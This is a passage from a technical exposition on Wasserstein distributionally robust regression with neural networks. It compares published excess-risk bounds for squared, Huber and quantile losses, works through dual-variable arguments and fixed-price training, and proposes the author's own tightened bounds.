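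Above the threshold, one can again match the cap K to the radius δ, though Liu and colleagues do not. Balancing K^(−2α/(d+1)) against δK gives a floor of δ^(2α/(d+1+2α)), up to logarithms. At δ = 0.01 and α = 2, the floor is 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.29 in ten, compared with 0.16 and 0.49 for Lipschitz losses.

The constants in the radius term are large. With d = 2, α = 2, n = 1,000,000 and σ_Y = 1, we get K = 19 and β = 27.6, and the two contributions above add up to about 8,400·δ. If |f0| ≤ 1, predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of at most 1 + 2δ, so the bound is useless for any radius above about 0.00012.

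### A shorter route at order 2

Most of that constant comes from clipping, and the following argument, an inference that does not appear in the work of Liu and colleagues, avoids it. The residual f(x) − y of a network in the class changes by at most K + 1 per unit of distance. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, moving the data by δ in W_2 raises the root mean squared residual by at most δ(K + 1). Hence

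R_{P,2}(f;δ) ≤ ( √R_P(f) + δ(K + 1) )².

This bound has the same form as the closed formula for linear regression, but with an inequality instead of an equality. It also holds for all orders above 2, because their balls are smaller. For a network with a mean squared residual of 1, K = 19 and δ = 0.001, it limits the gap between worst-case and nominal risk to 0.04, whereas the clipping argument with β = 27.6 gives a limit of 2.4. The factor log n in the radius term is thus an artefact of the proof.

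### Distance to the target under the squared loss

Under the squared loss, the excess nominal risk of f̂ is its mean squared distance to f0. Liu and colleagues show that this distance obeys the same bound as the excess worst-case risk:

E[(f̂(X) − f0(X))²] ≲ (log n)^(5/2)·n^(−2α/(2d+5α)) + δ·n^((d+1)/(2d+5α))·log n + δ²·log n.

Their proof first bounds the excess worst-case risk and then pays up to 16β(δ + δ²) + 8βδ more to return to the nominal risk. A direct comparison with the approximating network g gives a smaller radius term. Let S be the largest slope of g, and let D_n be the largest difference between average and expected loss over the class. Then

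R_P(f̂) ≤ R_{P_n}(f̂) + D_n

≤ R_{P_n,k}(f̂;δ) + D_n

≤ R_{P_n,k}(g;δ) + D_n

≤ ( √R_{P_n}(g) + δ(S + 1) )² + D_n.

The last step applies the root-mean-square argument to g alone, so the slope of f̂ does not enter. By the earlier estimate from the construction of Jiao and colleagues, S is at most of order K^(1/(d+1)), far below K. A radius up to n^(−(2α+1)/(2d+5α)) then leaves the rate unchanged. For α = 2 and a million observations, that limit is 0.007 in two dimensions and 0.1 in ten, compared with 0.001 in the proposition. This is also an inference. It suggests that robust training reduces accuracy on the sampled population by less than the published bound allows. It does not apply to the worst-case risk of f̂, which still depends on how steep f̂ is.

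Here f0 is the target for the population that produced the sample. When the responses are contaminated, the analyst wants the clean function instead. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the contamination adds g0(X) to each response, so least squares learns the clean function plus g0. If the mean square of g0 is at most δ², the contamination by itself contributes at most δ² to the squared error, far less than a term of order δK.

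### Huber loss: the price of the cutoff

The Huber loss limits the influence of outliers by equalling u²/2 for residuals u up to a cutoff τ in size and growing linearly with slope τ beyond it. In this section τ denotes this cutoff, not a training radius. Shen, Jiao and colleagues, in *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, fitted networks to four test functions with noise that was standard normal 80% of the time and had a standard deviation of 100 otherwise. Least squares fitted very poorly, while the Huber loss gave the best fits of the five losses they tried. For Lipschitz losses without distribution shift, they prove a rate of n^(−(1−1/p)α/(α+d)) when the response has only p > 1 finite moments and α ≤ 1.

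The Lipschitz constant of the Huber loss is τ, so Theorem 4.1 of Liu and colleagues, the main bound for Lipschitz losses, applies at every order k ≥ 1. To turn its excess risk into a distance, they use a calibration inequality by Fan, Gu and Zhou, who wrote *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (2022). If the noise is symmetric around zero, then

R_P(f) − R_P(f0) ≥ ¼·E[(f(X) − f0(X))²]

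for every f of size at most B, provided that τ is at least 4B and at least 2·(2v)^(1/r). Here v bounds the r-th absolute moment of the noise at every input.

The two conditions explain the factor ¼. The first keeps |f − f0| below τ/2, and the second, by Markov's inequality, keeps the noise below τ/2 at least half of the time. The residual then stays in the quadratic part of the loss, which contributes ½(f − f0)², and half of ½ is ¼. Symmetry removes the term linear in f − f0.

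The networks may reach outputs of size log n, so the inequality requires τ ≥ 4·log n. Liu and colleagues then obtain

E[(f̂(X) − f0(X))²] ≲ τ·(log n)^(3/2)·n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + τ·δ·n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)).

The cutoff multiplies both terms because every step of the proof uses the steepness of the loss. The cutoff does not change the threshold radius, but it must be at least 55 for a million observations.

The bound can be tightened in two places, though both improvements are inferences. The Huber loss has curvature at most 1, so under symmetric noise the nominal risk of g exceeds that of f0 by at most ½E[(g − f0)²]. The approximation error therefore enters squared, as it does for the squared loss, and the rate improves to n^(−2α/(2d+5α)), up to the factor τ and logarithms.

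The other improvement concerns the radius and holds only for k ≥ 2. The slope of the loss at a residual u is at most |u|, so the gap between worst-case and nominal risk is at most

δ(K + 1)·√E[(f(X) − Y)²] + ½·δ²(K + 1)².

This expression does not contain τ. With a mean squared residual of 1, K = 63, δ = 0.001 and τ = 55, it equals 0.066, while the steepness bound gives 3.5. Choosing order k = 2 therefore removes most of the increase in the bound caused by a high cutoff. Order 1 does not allow this improvement in general, because the opponent can concentrate the whole budget on a few residuals in the linear part of the loss.

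### Huber loss with asymmetric noise

The noise in a shifted population P′ can be asymmetric even if the noise in the sampled population is symmetric. Suppose the noise in P′ is 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so its mean is zero. With τ = 2, the derivative of the Huber loss is capped at 2 for the large errors, and the minimiser lies 0.78 below the mean. The gap falls to 0.44 at τ = 5 and is zero for τ ≥ 9.

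In general the bias shrinks as the cutoff rises, at a speed that depends on the tails. According to *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, it falls like a power of τ if the noise has only finitely many moments, and exponentially if the noise is sub-Gaussian. With r moments, the calibration inequality gains a linear term of size v·τ^(1−r), and the squared distance to f0′, the regression function of P′, is at most

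8·max{ 8v²·τ^(2−2r), R_{P′}(f) − R_{P′}(f0′) }.

For every P′ within W_1 distance δ of P, Liu and colleagues conclude that the mean squared distance between f̂ and f0′ is at most of the order of the larger of

τ·(log n)^(3/2)·n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + τ·δ·n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)) and τ^(2−2r).

A higher cutoff τ reduces the bias but increases the other terms. If we ignore logarithms and the radius, the bias and the other terms balance at τ = n^(α/((2d+3α)(2r−1))). The table gives the result for d = 2, α = 2 and a million observations, with constants set to 1.

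| Noise moments r | Cutoff τ | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | n^(−0.133) | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.7 | n^(−0.160) | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.4 | n^(−0.178) | 0.086 |
| r → ∞ | 1 | n^(−0.200) | 0.063 |

These cutoffs are far below the 55 that the same proposition requires at this sample size. For r = 2, the balanced cutoff n^(1/15) overtakes 4·log n only beyond about 10^38 observations, so the balanced rate is purely asymptotic. Clipping the networks at 1 instead of log n is enough for smooth targets and would lower that part of the requirement from 4·log n to 4, which n^(1/15) reaches at about a billion observations.

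The result also needs two conditions on P′ that the proposition leaves out. A ball of order 1 contains heavy-tailed distributions even when P has light tails, so the moment bound must hold for the shifted noise as well as the original noise. The function f0′ must also be smooth, and a tiny shift can violate this. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X. Let stripes of width δ, in two alternating colours, cover the interval. The opponent moves every input with Y = 1 to the nearest stripe of one colour and every input with Y = −1 to the nearest of the other. No point moves further than δ, yet X now determines Y exactly, and f0′ jumps between 1 and −1 from stripe to stripe. A network with slope far below 1/δ cannot follow these jumps, so its mean squared distance to f0′ stays near 1 or above, however much data there is.

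### Quantile loss

Quantile regression estimates the value that Y falls below with a chosen probability q, given X. Its loss is q per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − q per unit when it is too high. The loss's Lipschitz constant is the larger of q and 1 − q, which never exceeds 1, so the bound has no factor that grows with a cutoff.

A small excess risk implies a small error only if Y has enough probability near the quantile. Let f_q be the true quantile function and F(y | x) the conditional distribution function of Y. Liu and colleagues assume that F(f_q(x) + u | x) differs from q by at least ν·|u| whenever |u| ≤ c, for some constants ν and c. If a prediction at x is off by t, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by

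∫₀ᵗ ( F(f_q(x) + u | x) − q ) du,

which is at least ν·t²/2 for |t| ≤ c and grows at least linearly beyond that. The excess risk therefore controls the mean of min(t², |t|), and the main theorem gives

E[min(|f̂ − f_q|², |f̂ − f_q|)] ≲ (log n)^(3/2)·n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + δ·n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)).

If the fitted network's output never exceeds c − 1 in absolute value, the left side can be the mean squared distance. The function f_q may be the quantile function of any distribution within W_1 distance δ of P, and Liu and colleagues state that f_q must be smooth. The assumption on ν must also hold for that distribution.

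The leading constant for the squared distance is at least 2/ν and depends strongly on the quantile. For standard normal noise, ν cannot exceed the density at the quantile, so 2/ν is at least 5 for the median and 75 for the 99th percentile.

Quantiles are also more sensitive than means to a small shift in W_1. A shift of size 0.01 changes the mean of Y by at most 0.01, but it can change the median of a standard normal response by about 0.22, because the opponent only needs to move the mass between 0 and 0.22 up to 0.22. The squared change is 0.05, five times the radius. A term proportional to δ in the squared distance is therefore natural for quantiles of a shifted population, though this example does not justify the extra factor K.

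### What is known exactly for linear quantile regression

For linear predictors w·x + s on an unbounded space, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* solves the robust problem at every order. The smallest worst-case risk equals the minimum over w and s of

average quantile loss + c·δ·‖(w, −1)‖_*,

where ‖(w, −1)‖_* is the largest change in the residual per unit of distance. With 1/k + 1/k* = 1 as before, the factor is

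c = ( (1 − q)·q^k* + q·(1 − q)^k* )^(1/k*).

At k = 1 this becomes the larger of q and 1 − q, and at k = ∞ it becomes 2q(1 − q). The formula is the average slope from the first-order expansion. A fraction 1 − q of the data lies above the fitted quantile, where the loss has slope q, and the rest lies below, where the slope is 1 − q. For this loss, the first-order penalty is exact at every radius once the intercept is adjusted.

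The robust method has the same slopes w as ordinary penalised regression, but for k > 1 that adjustment shifts its intercept. The table gives the factor and the shift (in units of δ·‖(w, −1)‖_*) for q = 0.9.

| Order k | Penalty factor c | Intercept shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| ∞ | 0.18 | 0.80 |

In the same units at order 2, the opponent raises the residuals of the top tenth of the data by 3 and lowers the others by one third. This opens a gap between the two groups, and the robust intercept lies inside it. For the median, c is ½ at every order and the intercept does not move, so the order has no effect.

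If an analyst tunes the product c·δ on the data, the slopes are the same at every order, and k affects only the intercept. At a fixed δ, the order also changes the slopes, because it changes the penalty.

The paper also proves that, for k > 1, quantile losses are the only convex losses, up to shifts and a positive scale factor, for which optimising the intercept leaves the nominal risk plus a fixed multiple of δ for every distribution and radius. The squared loss lacks this property because its worst-case risk contains a product of δ and the root mean squared residual.

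Whether the shifted intercept helps depends on the sample. For q above ½, the shift lowers the expected loss on new data if the penalised fit covers less than a fraction q of new responses, and would still cover less than q after any smaller shift. Fits to small samples tend to undercover in this way. In a simulation with 30 inputs, q = 0.9, k = 2 and a radius of n^(−1/2), the true intercept was 6.41. With 50 observations, the average estimates were 3.20 for ordinary training, 4.44 for the penalised fit and 7.21 for the robust one. With 200 observations they were 6.00, 6.12 and 7.73, so the robust intercept was the least accurate. In the paper's test-loss comparison at the same q and k, the robust method was ahead at 50 and 100 observations, but its lead had narrowed by 200.

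Part of this carries over to networks. The residual of a network in NN(W, L, K) changes by at most K + 1 per unit of distance, so a shift of δ in the data moves the distribution of the residual by at most δ(K + 1) in W_k. If the network has a free intercept, applying the one-dimensional version of the linear result to the residual shows that the lowest worst-case risk over that intercept exceeds the lowest nominal risk by at most c·δ(K + 1). This inferred bound has c in place of the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For the 90th percentile at order 2, the bound falls from 0.9·δ(K + 1) to 0.3·δ(K + 1), so a higher order reduces the constant but doesn't change the dependence on δK.

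## Bounds obtained through the dual variable

The term δK in the bounds of Liu and colleagues arises because their proof replaces every worst-case risk with a nominal risk. The dual formula allows a more direct comparison because it expresses the worst-case risks around P and P_n through the same transport penalty γ. Subtracting one from the other then cancels the part that contains the radius.

Lee and Raginsky use this idea for general classes of loss functions. They assume that the data space has a finite diameter D, the largest distance between any two points, and that the opponent cannot move data outside it. Every loss in the class lies between 0 and B and changes by at most S per unit of distance. For networks, S is Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1).

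### Cancelling the radius

Write φ_{γ,f}(z) for the largest value of the loss of f minus the transport penalty, starting from the point z. Let γ̂ be the price that solves the dual problem for the fitted function f̂ on the sample. Then

R_{P_n,k}(f̂;δ) = γ̂·δ^k + E_{P_n}[φ_{γ̂,f̂}(Z)].

Around P this price need not be optimal, but every price gives an upper bound:

R_{P,k}(f̂;δ) ≤ γ̂·δ^k + E_P[φ_{γ̂,f̂}(Z)].

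Subtracting the first line from the second removes γ̂·δ^k:

R_{P,k}(f̂;δ) − R_{P_n,k}(f̂;δ) ≤ E_P[φ_{γ̂,f̂}(Z)] − E_{P_n}[φ_{γ̂,f̂}(Z)].

The remaining gap is between a population mean and a sample average, as in ordinary learning theory. Because γ̂ and f̂ both depend on the sample, the proof has to bound this gap for all pairs of γ and f at once. The bound for the robust problem is therefore larger than the ordinary one only because the class has one extra parameter, γ.

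The larger class, which consists of the functions φ, is easy to cover. If two losses differ by at most s everywhere, their functions φ with the same dual variable also differ by at most s. If two values of the dual variable differ by t, the corresponding functions φ for the same loss differ by at most D^k·t, because no point moves farther than D. If the dual variable lies in a finite interval, a cover of the losses combined with a grid on that interval therefore covers all the functions φ.

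### How high the price can go

Lemma 1 of Lee and Raginsky supplies that interval. The optimal price satisfies

γ ≤ S/δ^(k−1).

The paper proves the lemma by optimising over the length of a move, but it also follows directly from the steepness bound. Since φ_{γ,f} is never below the loss, γ·δ^k is at most the gap between worst-case and nominal risk. By the steepness bound, that gap is at most δ·S. Dividing by δ^k gives the lemma's bound, γ ≤ S/δ^{k−1}.

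At order 1, the dual variable is at most S for any radius δ. At higher orders k, both the lemma's upper bound and the dual variable tend to infinity as δ shrinks to zero. For a loss with constant slope S on a long line, the dual variable is exactly S/(k·δ^(k−1)), so the lemma overstates it only by a factor of k.

With this interval, the entropy integral bounds the gap for all pairs at once. Let C be the integral of √(log N(u)) over all scales u, where N(u) now counts the losses needed to come within u of every loss at every point of the data space. The data alone do not suffice here, because the opponent can move mass to places where there are none. Theorem 2 of Lee and Raginsky then states that, with probability at least 1 − η, the excess worst-case risk of f̂ relative to the best function in the class is at most

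48·C/√n + 48·S·D^k/(√n·δ^(k−1)) + 3B·√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

The first and last terms also occur in ordinary learning. The middle term arises because the dual variable is unknown. At order 1 it is 48·S·D/√n, which does not depend on the radius δ and vanishes as the sample size n increases. At higher orders it also vanishes as n increases with δ fixed, but it grows without bound as δ tends to zero.

Lee and Raginsky derive the order-1 bound for the squared loss and a single neuron s(w·x), where s is smooth and bounded and the weight vector w has length at most 1. With one input between −1 and 1, responses in the same range, and the hyperbolic tangent for s, the loss is at most 4. The first two terms of the bound total 1,824/√n, of which 1,536/√n comes from the dual variable, so the bound only drops below 4 after about 208,000 observations.

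### Small radii

The blow-up as δ tends to zero cannot reflect the true excess risk, because the robust problem then becomes ordinary training, whose excess risk does not blow up. Bounding the excess risk through the nominal risk instead gives a radius term of 2δS relative to the best function in the class, and this term vanishes with δ. Both bounds hold, so the smaller can be used.

Without constants, the two radius terms are equal when

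S·D^k/(√n·δ^(k−1)) = δ·S, so δ = D·n^(−1/(2k)).

The detour gives the better bound below this crossing radius, and the dual variable gives the better bound above it. With D = 1 and a million observations, the crossing lies at 0.001 for order 1, 0.032 for order 2 and 0.1 for order 3. The smaller of the two terms is largest at the crossing, where it equals S·D·n^(−1/(2k)), so its rate there is slower for higher orders k. The threshold n^(−1/(2k)) that Kwon and colleagues found for their gradient penalty has the same origin, since their bound also contains the term n^(−1/2)·δ^(1−k).

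Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, criticise how these bounds behave at small radii. They study classifiers whose inputs an attacker can alter, and bound the attacker's effect by the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of order 1. According to them, the bound in the first version of Lee and Raginsky's paper went to infinity as the radius shrank. The revised bound no longer does so at order 1, but it does not reduce to the ordinary bound at δ = 0 because it does not contain the radius.

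Their repair narrows the interval of prices. For a given loss and sample, let λ⁺ be the lowest price at which no sample point is worth moving. If the radius is at least B/λ⁺, the optimal price is at most B/δ. If it is smaller, the price lies between λ⁺ and a lower limit that rises to λ⁺ as δ tends to zero. In the bound, the length Λ of the resulting interval replaces S:

12√π·Λ·D/√n.

The repair also needs less smoothness, because the slope limit may differ from one loss and one starting point to the next.

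The gain is real at large radii. With B = 1 and S = 10, a radius of 0.5 limits the dual variable to 2 instead of 10. Tu and colleagues explain that a strong adversary makes different functions perform alike, which leaves less to learn. But their claim that the extra term vanishes at δ = 0 does not hold in general, because the interval has to contain the dual variables of all losses in the class. If the class contains both a flat loss, with λ⁺ = 0, and a steep one with λ⁺ = S, then Λ is still S at δ = 0. Taking the smaller of the two bounds is a simpler fix, since 2δS is zero at δ = 0.

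### A logarithm in place of a power

The power of δ in Theorem 2 comes from a loose step in its proof. Lee and Raginsky integrate over all scales u up to infinity, so the part of the integral for the dual variable γ grows in proportion to the length of the interval that contains γ. But the functions φ_{γ,f} lie between 0 and B, so a single function covers them all at any scale above B. Liu and colleagues use a version of the entropy integral that stops at B. The following two improvements are inferences from the proof and do not appear in either paper.

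A grid of at most 1 + S·D^k/(δ^(k−1)·u) prices is fine enough at scale u. Stopping the integral at B gives

∫₀^B √(log(1 + A/u)) du ≤ B·√(1 + log(1 + A/B)), with A = S·D^k/δ^(k−1).

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality and the fact that log(B/u) has mean 1 when u is uniform between 0 and B. The radius term of Theorem 2 becomes

24·B·√(1 + log(1 + S·D^k/(B·δ^(k−1))))/√n.

The square root of a logarithm replaces the power of 1/δ. For the single neuron, the dual variable contributes 172 instead of 1,536, and the bound drops below 4 at about 13,000 observations.

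Even the logarithm can go. When the price is high, the opponent hardly moves anything, and φ_{γ,f} is nearly equal to the loss itself. All prices above some level therefore give almost the same function, and one grid point can stand for them. At order 2, for example, φ_{γ,f} exceeds the loss by at most S²/(4γ), so at scale u no grid has to extend beyond γ = S²/(4u). At every finite order, about (1 + S·D/u)^k prices suffice, and this number does not depend on δ. The radius term is then at most

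24·B·√(k·(1 + log(1 + 2S·D/B)))/√n

for every radius. At order ∞ there is no price to cover.

The table compares the radius terms, including constants, at order 2 for S = D = B = 1 and a million observations.

| Radius δ | Through the nominal risk | Theorem 2 | Integral stopped at B | Free of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
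| 0.001 | 0.002 | 48 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 480 | 0.077 | 0.049 |

With the tighter integral, the dual bound becomes smaller than the detour bound at a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm, for every Wasserstein order k. The crossing at n^(−1/(2k)) and the slower rate at higher k come from the loose integral, so they are not evidence that higher orders are harder to learn.

### Networks on a bounded data space

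The same argument applies to the network class if the inputs lie in the unit cube, the responses lie between −1 and 1, and the opponent must keep them there. For data with physical limits, such as pixel intensities or percentages, this restriction rules out only impossible values. The robust training problem must use the same limits. The networks can be clipped to [−1, 1] because the smooth competitors never exceed 1 in absolute value. If the loss is Lipschitz and zero at zero, then B = 2·Lip(ℓ).

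The excess worst-case risk again splits into two parts, the estimation error and the difference between the approximating network g and the best smooth function f*. The covering number of the networks contributes W²L·log(KL/u) to the estimation error, and the dual variables add only about k·log(K/u). The covering bound of Liu and colleagues holds at every input in the cube, so it also applies at the points to which the adversary may move data.

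The approximation part no longer needs the nominal risk. Every distribution Q in the ball now lives on the cube, where g stays close to f*. Hence, for each of them,

R_Q(g) − R_Q(f*) ≤ Lip(ℓ)·(largest difference between g and f* on the cube) ≲ K^(−α/(d+1)),

and the worst-case risks differ by no more than that. Together,

excess ≲ √(W²L·log(KL)/n) + √(k·log(K)/n) + K^(−α/(d+1)).

This bound, also an inference from the published proofs, no longer contains the term δK. Apart from logarithms and the small middle term, it is the same as the bound for ordinary regression with the same networks and loss.

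Stopping the entropy integral at B avoids an extra term of order K/√n, which Theorem 2 as published, with S = Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1), would add at order 1. For α = 1, d = 2 and a million observations, the cap is K = 373 and this term is 0.37, compared with 0.14 for each of the other two. For α ≥ 2, the width W is at least of order K, so the extra term would not change the rate.

The new bound has no δK term, so there is no reason to lower the cap as the radius grows. For α = 2, d = 2 and a million observations, the cap stays at 63 and the estimation and approximation terms add up to 0.13 at every radius, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound through the nominal risk was 0.33 at δ = 0.01 and 0.80 at δ = 0.1, even after re-tuning the cap. The new bound tends to zero as n grows even if the radius is held fixed to cover contamination or a population shift.

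It also distinguishes robust training from ordinary training, which the bound with δK could not do. In the earlier example where every observation has X = 0 and Y = 0, ordinary training can have an excess of δK at any sample size, and clipping at 1 does not change this if δK is at most 1. Ordinary training over this class therefore has no bound that is independent of the radius and vanishes as n grows, although robust training does.

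The radius δ still affects the excess nominal risk under a particular distribution P′ in the ball, because converting from the worst case can add as much as 2(d + 1)·Lip(ℓ)·δ, as before. Under the absolute loss with d = 2 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.06. It is proportional to δ, with a factor that depends on the slope of the target class instead of the cap K.

For the squared loss, which bound is smaller depends on δ. On the bounded space, the dual argument works at every order, including order 1, but the approximation error is no longer squared. Squaring it relied on f0 minimizing the risk under P, and f0 may not minimize the risk under the other distributions in the ball. For α = 2, d = 2 and a million observations, the rate is therefore 0.063 instead of 0.019. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the dual bound is smaller once δ exceeds about 0.005.

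This argument needs the bounded space. Without it, g need not be close to f* at the inputs the opponent may choose, and the loss is unbounded because the response can move arbitrarily far. Extending the result to unbounded spaces would require controlling how much mass the opponent can benefit from moving to distant points.

### When one good function is enough

The bounds so far assume that every loss in the class has a bounded slope. The example with the safe and fragile rules shows that learning can succeed without this assumption. Let a be the fragile rule's loss from the point 1 onward, which was 100 in the earlier calculations.

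On the sample, the opponent attacks the fragile rule by moving mass from the largest observation, Z_max, up to 1. The radius allows a mass of δ^k/(1 − Z_max)^k, so the fragile rule's worst-case risk is

a·δ^k/(1 − Z_max)^k.

The robust method rejects the rule when this exceeds the safe rule's loss of 1, that is, when some observation lies within δ·a^(1/k) of the danger zone. The probability that none does is

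(1 − δ·a^(1/k))^n.

This formula is valid for samples of up to *a* observations, because a single sample point then carries enough mass. At order 1, with δ = 0.005 and ten observations, it gives a failure probability of 0.001, matching the earlier calculation. At order 2 the failure probability is higher because the opponent is weaker. It is 0.95^10, or 0.60, with ten observations and falls to 0.006 with 100.

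A smaller radius reduces the excess risk from the wrong choice but makes that choice more likely. The fragile rule's excess worst-case risk at order 1 is 9 for δ = 0.005 and 3.5 for δ = 0.001. With ten observations, multiplying these values by the probability of the wrong choice gives an average excess of 0.009 and 1.2, respectively. For ordinary training, the excess at δ = 0.005 is 9 regardless of the sample size.

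Lee and Raginsky also use the example to show that some dependence on the radius is unavoidable when losses can jump. For any radius δ, one can choose the height a so that the method fails with a given probability, and the excess risk is then of order δ^(−k²/(k+1)). With ten observations, order 1 and a failure probability of 5%, δ = 0.005 gives a height of 52 and an excess risk of 4.2, while δ = 0.0005 gives 518 and 15.4. The two rules are indistinguishable on the data at every height, so a complexity measure computed only from the data, such as the Rademacher complexity of the two losses, cannot reflect the difference.

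Their Theorem 3 replaces the slope limit with a condition on a single function. The class must contain one function whose loss at z is at most C₀ times the k-th power of the distance from z to some fixed point. For the squared loss at order 2, predicting zero qualifies with C₀ = 1. This one function limits the price for the fitted function, because γ̂·δ^k is at most the worst-case risk of f̂ on the sample, which is at most that of any other function in the class. The result is

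γ ≤ C₀·2^(k−1)·(1 + (D/δ)^k),

and the radius term in the excess-risk bound becomes

24·C₀·(2D)^k·(1 + (D/δ)^k)/√n.

The bound falls as δ grows, as in the example. The safe rule's loss is 1 everywhere, so it does not meet the condition, which requires zero loss at the fixed point. The same reasoning still gives γ ≤ 1/δ^k for this rule.

The powers of 1/δ in this term again come from integrating too far. For losses bounded by B, the price is at most B/δ^k without any smoothness condition, and stopping the integral at B gives a radius term of

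24·B·√(1 + log(1 + (D/δ)^k))/√n.

With k = 2, D = B = C₀ = 1, δ = 0.1 and a million observations, this bound is 0.057, while Theorem 3 gives 9.7. The bound is again an inference, and it does not contradict the example, where the excess risk grows only because the largest loss B also grows.

### Fixing the price in advance

Searching for the best price for every candidate function makes training expensive. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed choosing γ once and minimising the average of φ_{γ,f} over the sample. By duality this average is

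max over Q of { R_Q(f) − γ·W_k(Q, P_n)^k },

so the opponent may choose any distribution but pays for the distance. If the gradient of the loss changes gradually and γ is large enough, the search for the worst position of each data point is a concave problem, which gradient ascent solves. Tu and colleagues object that so large a price permits only a small amount of robustness. ReLU networks pose a further difficulty, because at a kink where the loss bends upwards no quadratic penalty makes the problem concave.

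Liu and colleagues analyse this estimator for networks, under a Lipschitz loss and bounded responses. They measure its quality by the excess of E_P[φ_{γ,f}(Z)] over the smallest value that any smooth function or network attains. Their Theorem 6.3 bounds it by

√(W²L·log(KL)/n)·log n + K^(−α/(d+1)),

up to a constant. There is no radius term and γ does not appear. With K chosen from n, the rate is n^(−α/(2d+3α)), as for the estimator with a small radius.

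The reason is the same cancellation as before. If two functions f differ by at most s, their φ_{γ,f} differ by at most Lip(ℓ)·s for every value of γ, so the analysis of ordinary regression carries over with φ in place of the loss. Since γ is fixed, the proof does not need a grid of γ values. The result looks stronger than the bound with δK mainly because the proof does not use the nominal risk as an intermediate step.

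The penalty returns when one asks for the excess nominal risk under P. Let S_f be the Lipschitz constant of the loss of f. For k > 1, Lemma 6.2 states that

R_P(f) ≤ E_P[φ_{γ,f}(Z)] ≤ R_P(f) + c_k·S_f^(k/(k−1))·γ^(−1/(k−1)),

with c_k = (1 − 1/k)·k^(−1/(k−1)). The upper bound is the largest value of S_f·t − γ·t^k over all distances t. At order 2 it adds S_f²/(4γ). At order 1 it adds (S_f − γ)·D if S_f exceeds γ, and nothing otherwise.

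Now let f* be the smooth function with the smallest nominal risk and let ε be the bound of Theorem 6.3. Then

R_P(f̂) ≤ E_P[φ_{γ,f̂}(Z)]

≤ E_P[φ_{γ,f*}(Z)] + ε

≤ R_P(f*) + c_k·S_{f*}^(k/(k−1))·γ^(−1/(k−1)) + ε.

The first step holds for every function, however steep, because φ is never below the loss. Only the last step uses a slope, that of f*, so the bound in Proposition 6.4 of Liu and colleagues depends on the steepness of the smooth target class and not on the cap K. For k > 1, the proposition writes the penalty with Lip(ℓ) alone and includes the target's contribution in the hidden constant. At order 1, it requires γ ≥ 2·Lip(ℓ) for the penalty to vanish. With the corrected slope of smooth functions, (d + 1)·Lip(ℓ) is a safe threshold.

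The same penalty carries over to the Huber and quantile losses through the calibration inequalities. For the Huber loss with cutoff τ and Wasserstein order 2, it is of order τ²/(4γ). With a million observations, τ must be at least 55, so γ must be about 12,000 to reduce this term to 0.063. Corollary 6.5 also omits the factor τ from the estimation and approximation terms, although both scale with the steepness of the loss and τ grows with n.

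### Which radius a price implies

A fixed price has no single radius. Lemma 6.1 of Liu and colleagues describes the correspondence for a continuous loss on a closed and bounded data space. For each data point z, let T(z) be a position at which the loss minus the penalty is largest. The implied radius is the k-th root of the mean k-th power of the distance moved,

δ′ = (E‖Z − T(Z)‖^k)^(1/k),

and at this radius the worst-case risk is exactly γ·δ′^k + E_P[φ_{γ,f}(Z)]. On a sample, one computes δ′ by moving each observation to its worst position and averaging. In the earlier example with the loss z² at order 2, the price γ = 11 stretches every z by 10%, so the implied radius is 0.1.

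The implied radius depends on f. For a loss with constant slope S_f on a long line, the worst case at order 2 moves every point by S_f/(2γ), which is the implied radius. With γ = 5, a slope of 1 gives a radius of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, while a slope of 10 gives a radius of 1.0 and a penalty of 5. A fixed radius of 0.1 would give penalties of 0.1 and 1. A fixed γ therefore penalizes steep functions more than a fixed radius does, because its penalty grows with the square of the slope.

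The order changes how γ translates into a radius. The table gives the implied radius for a slope of 1.

| Order k | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

At order 10, a hundredfold increase in γ reduces the radius by less than half, because the k-th power puts almost no penalty on moves shorter than 1. At order 1, γ no longer determines the radius. Any γ above the slope S_f gives an implied radius of zero, and any γ below it sends the mass to the edge of the data space, so for this loss all radii in between correspond to γ = S_f.

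For a particular radius δ, Lee and Raginsky suggest running the fixed-γ method over a grid of γ values and picking the one that gives the smallest dual objective, γ·δ^k plus the average of φ. They note that Lemma 1 limits the grid to the interval from 0 to S/δ^(k−1). At order 1 the interval does not depend on δ, while at order 2 with δ = 0.01 it extends to 100·S.

At order 1, a single well-chosen price also protects against all radii at once. Suppose that γ = (d + 1)·Lip(ℓ) and that f*, the smooth function with the smallest nominal risk, has the smallest nominal risk of all functions. The penalty for f* is then zero, and the dual upper bound gives, for every δ,

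R_{P,1}(f̂;δ) ≤ γ·δ + E_P[φ_{γ,f̂}(Z)] ≤ γ·δ + R_P(f*) + ε.

No function has a worst-case risk below R_P(f*), so the excess worst-case risk of f̂ is at most (d + 1)·Lip(ℓ)·δ + ε. This bound is an inference from the lemmas of Liu and colleagues, and it requires the bounded data space and an exact solution of the training problem. Under the absolute loss with two inputs, γ is 3, so the radius term at δ = 0.01 is 0.03, compared with 0.63 for δK at K = 63. The analyst also does not have to know the radius before training.

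## How large the radius should be

The right size for δ depends on what the ball is for. The ball may need to contain the distribution that produced the sample, only make the training objective an upper bound on the true risk, or reach a different population. With ten inputs and a million observations, the radii needed for these aims differ by a factor of several hundred.

### A ball that contains the true distribution

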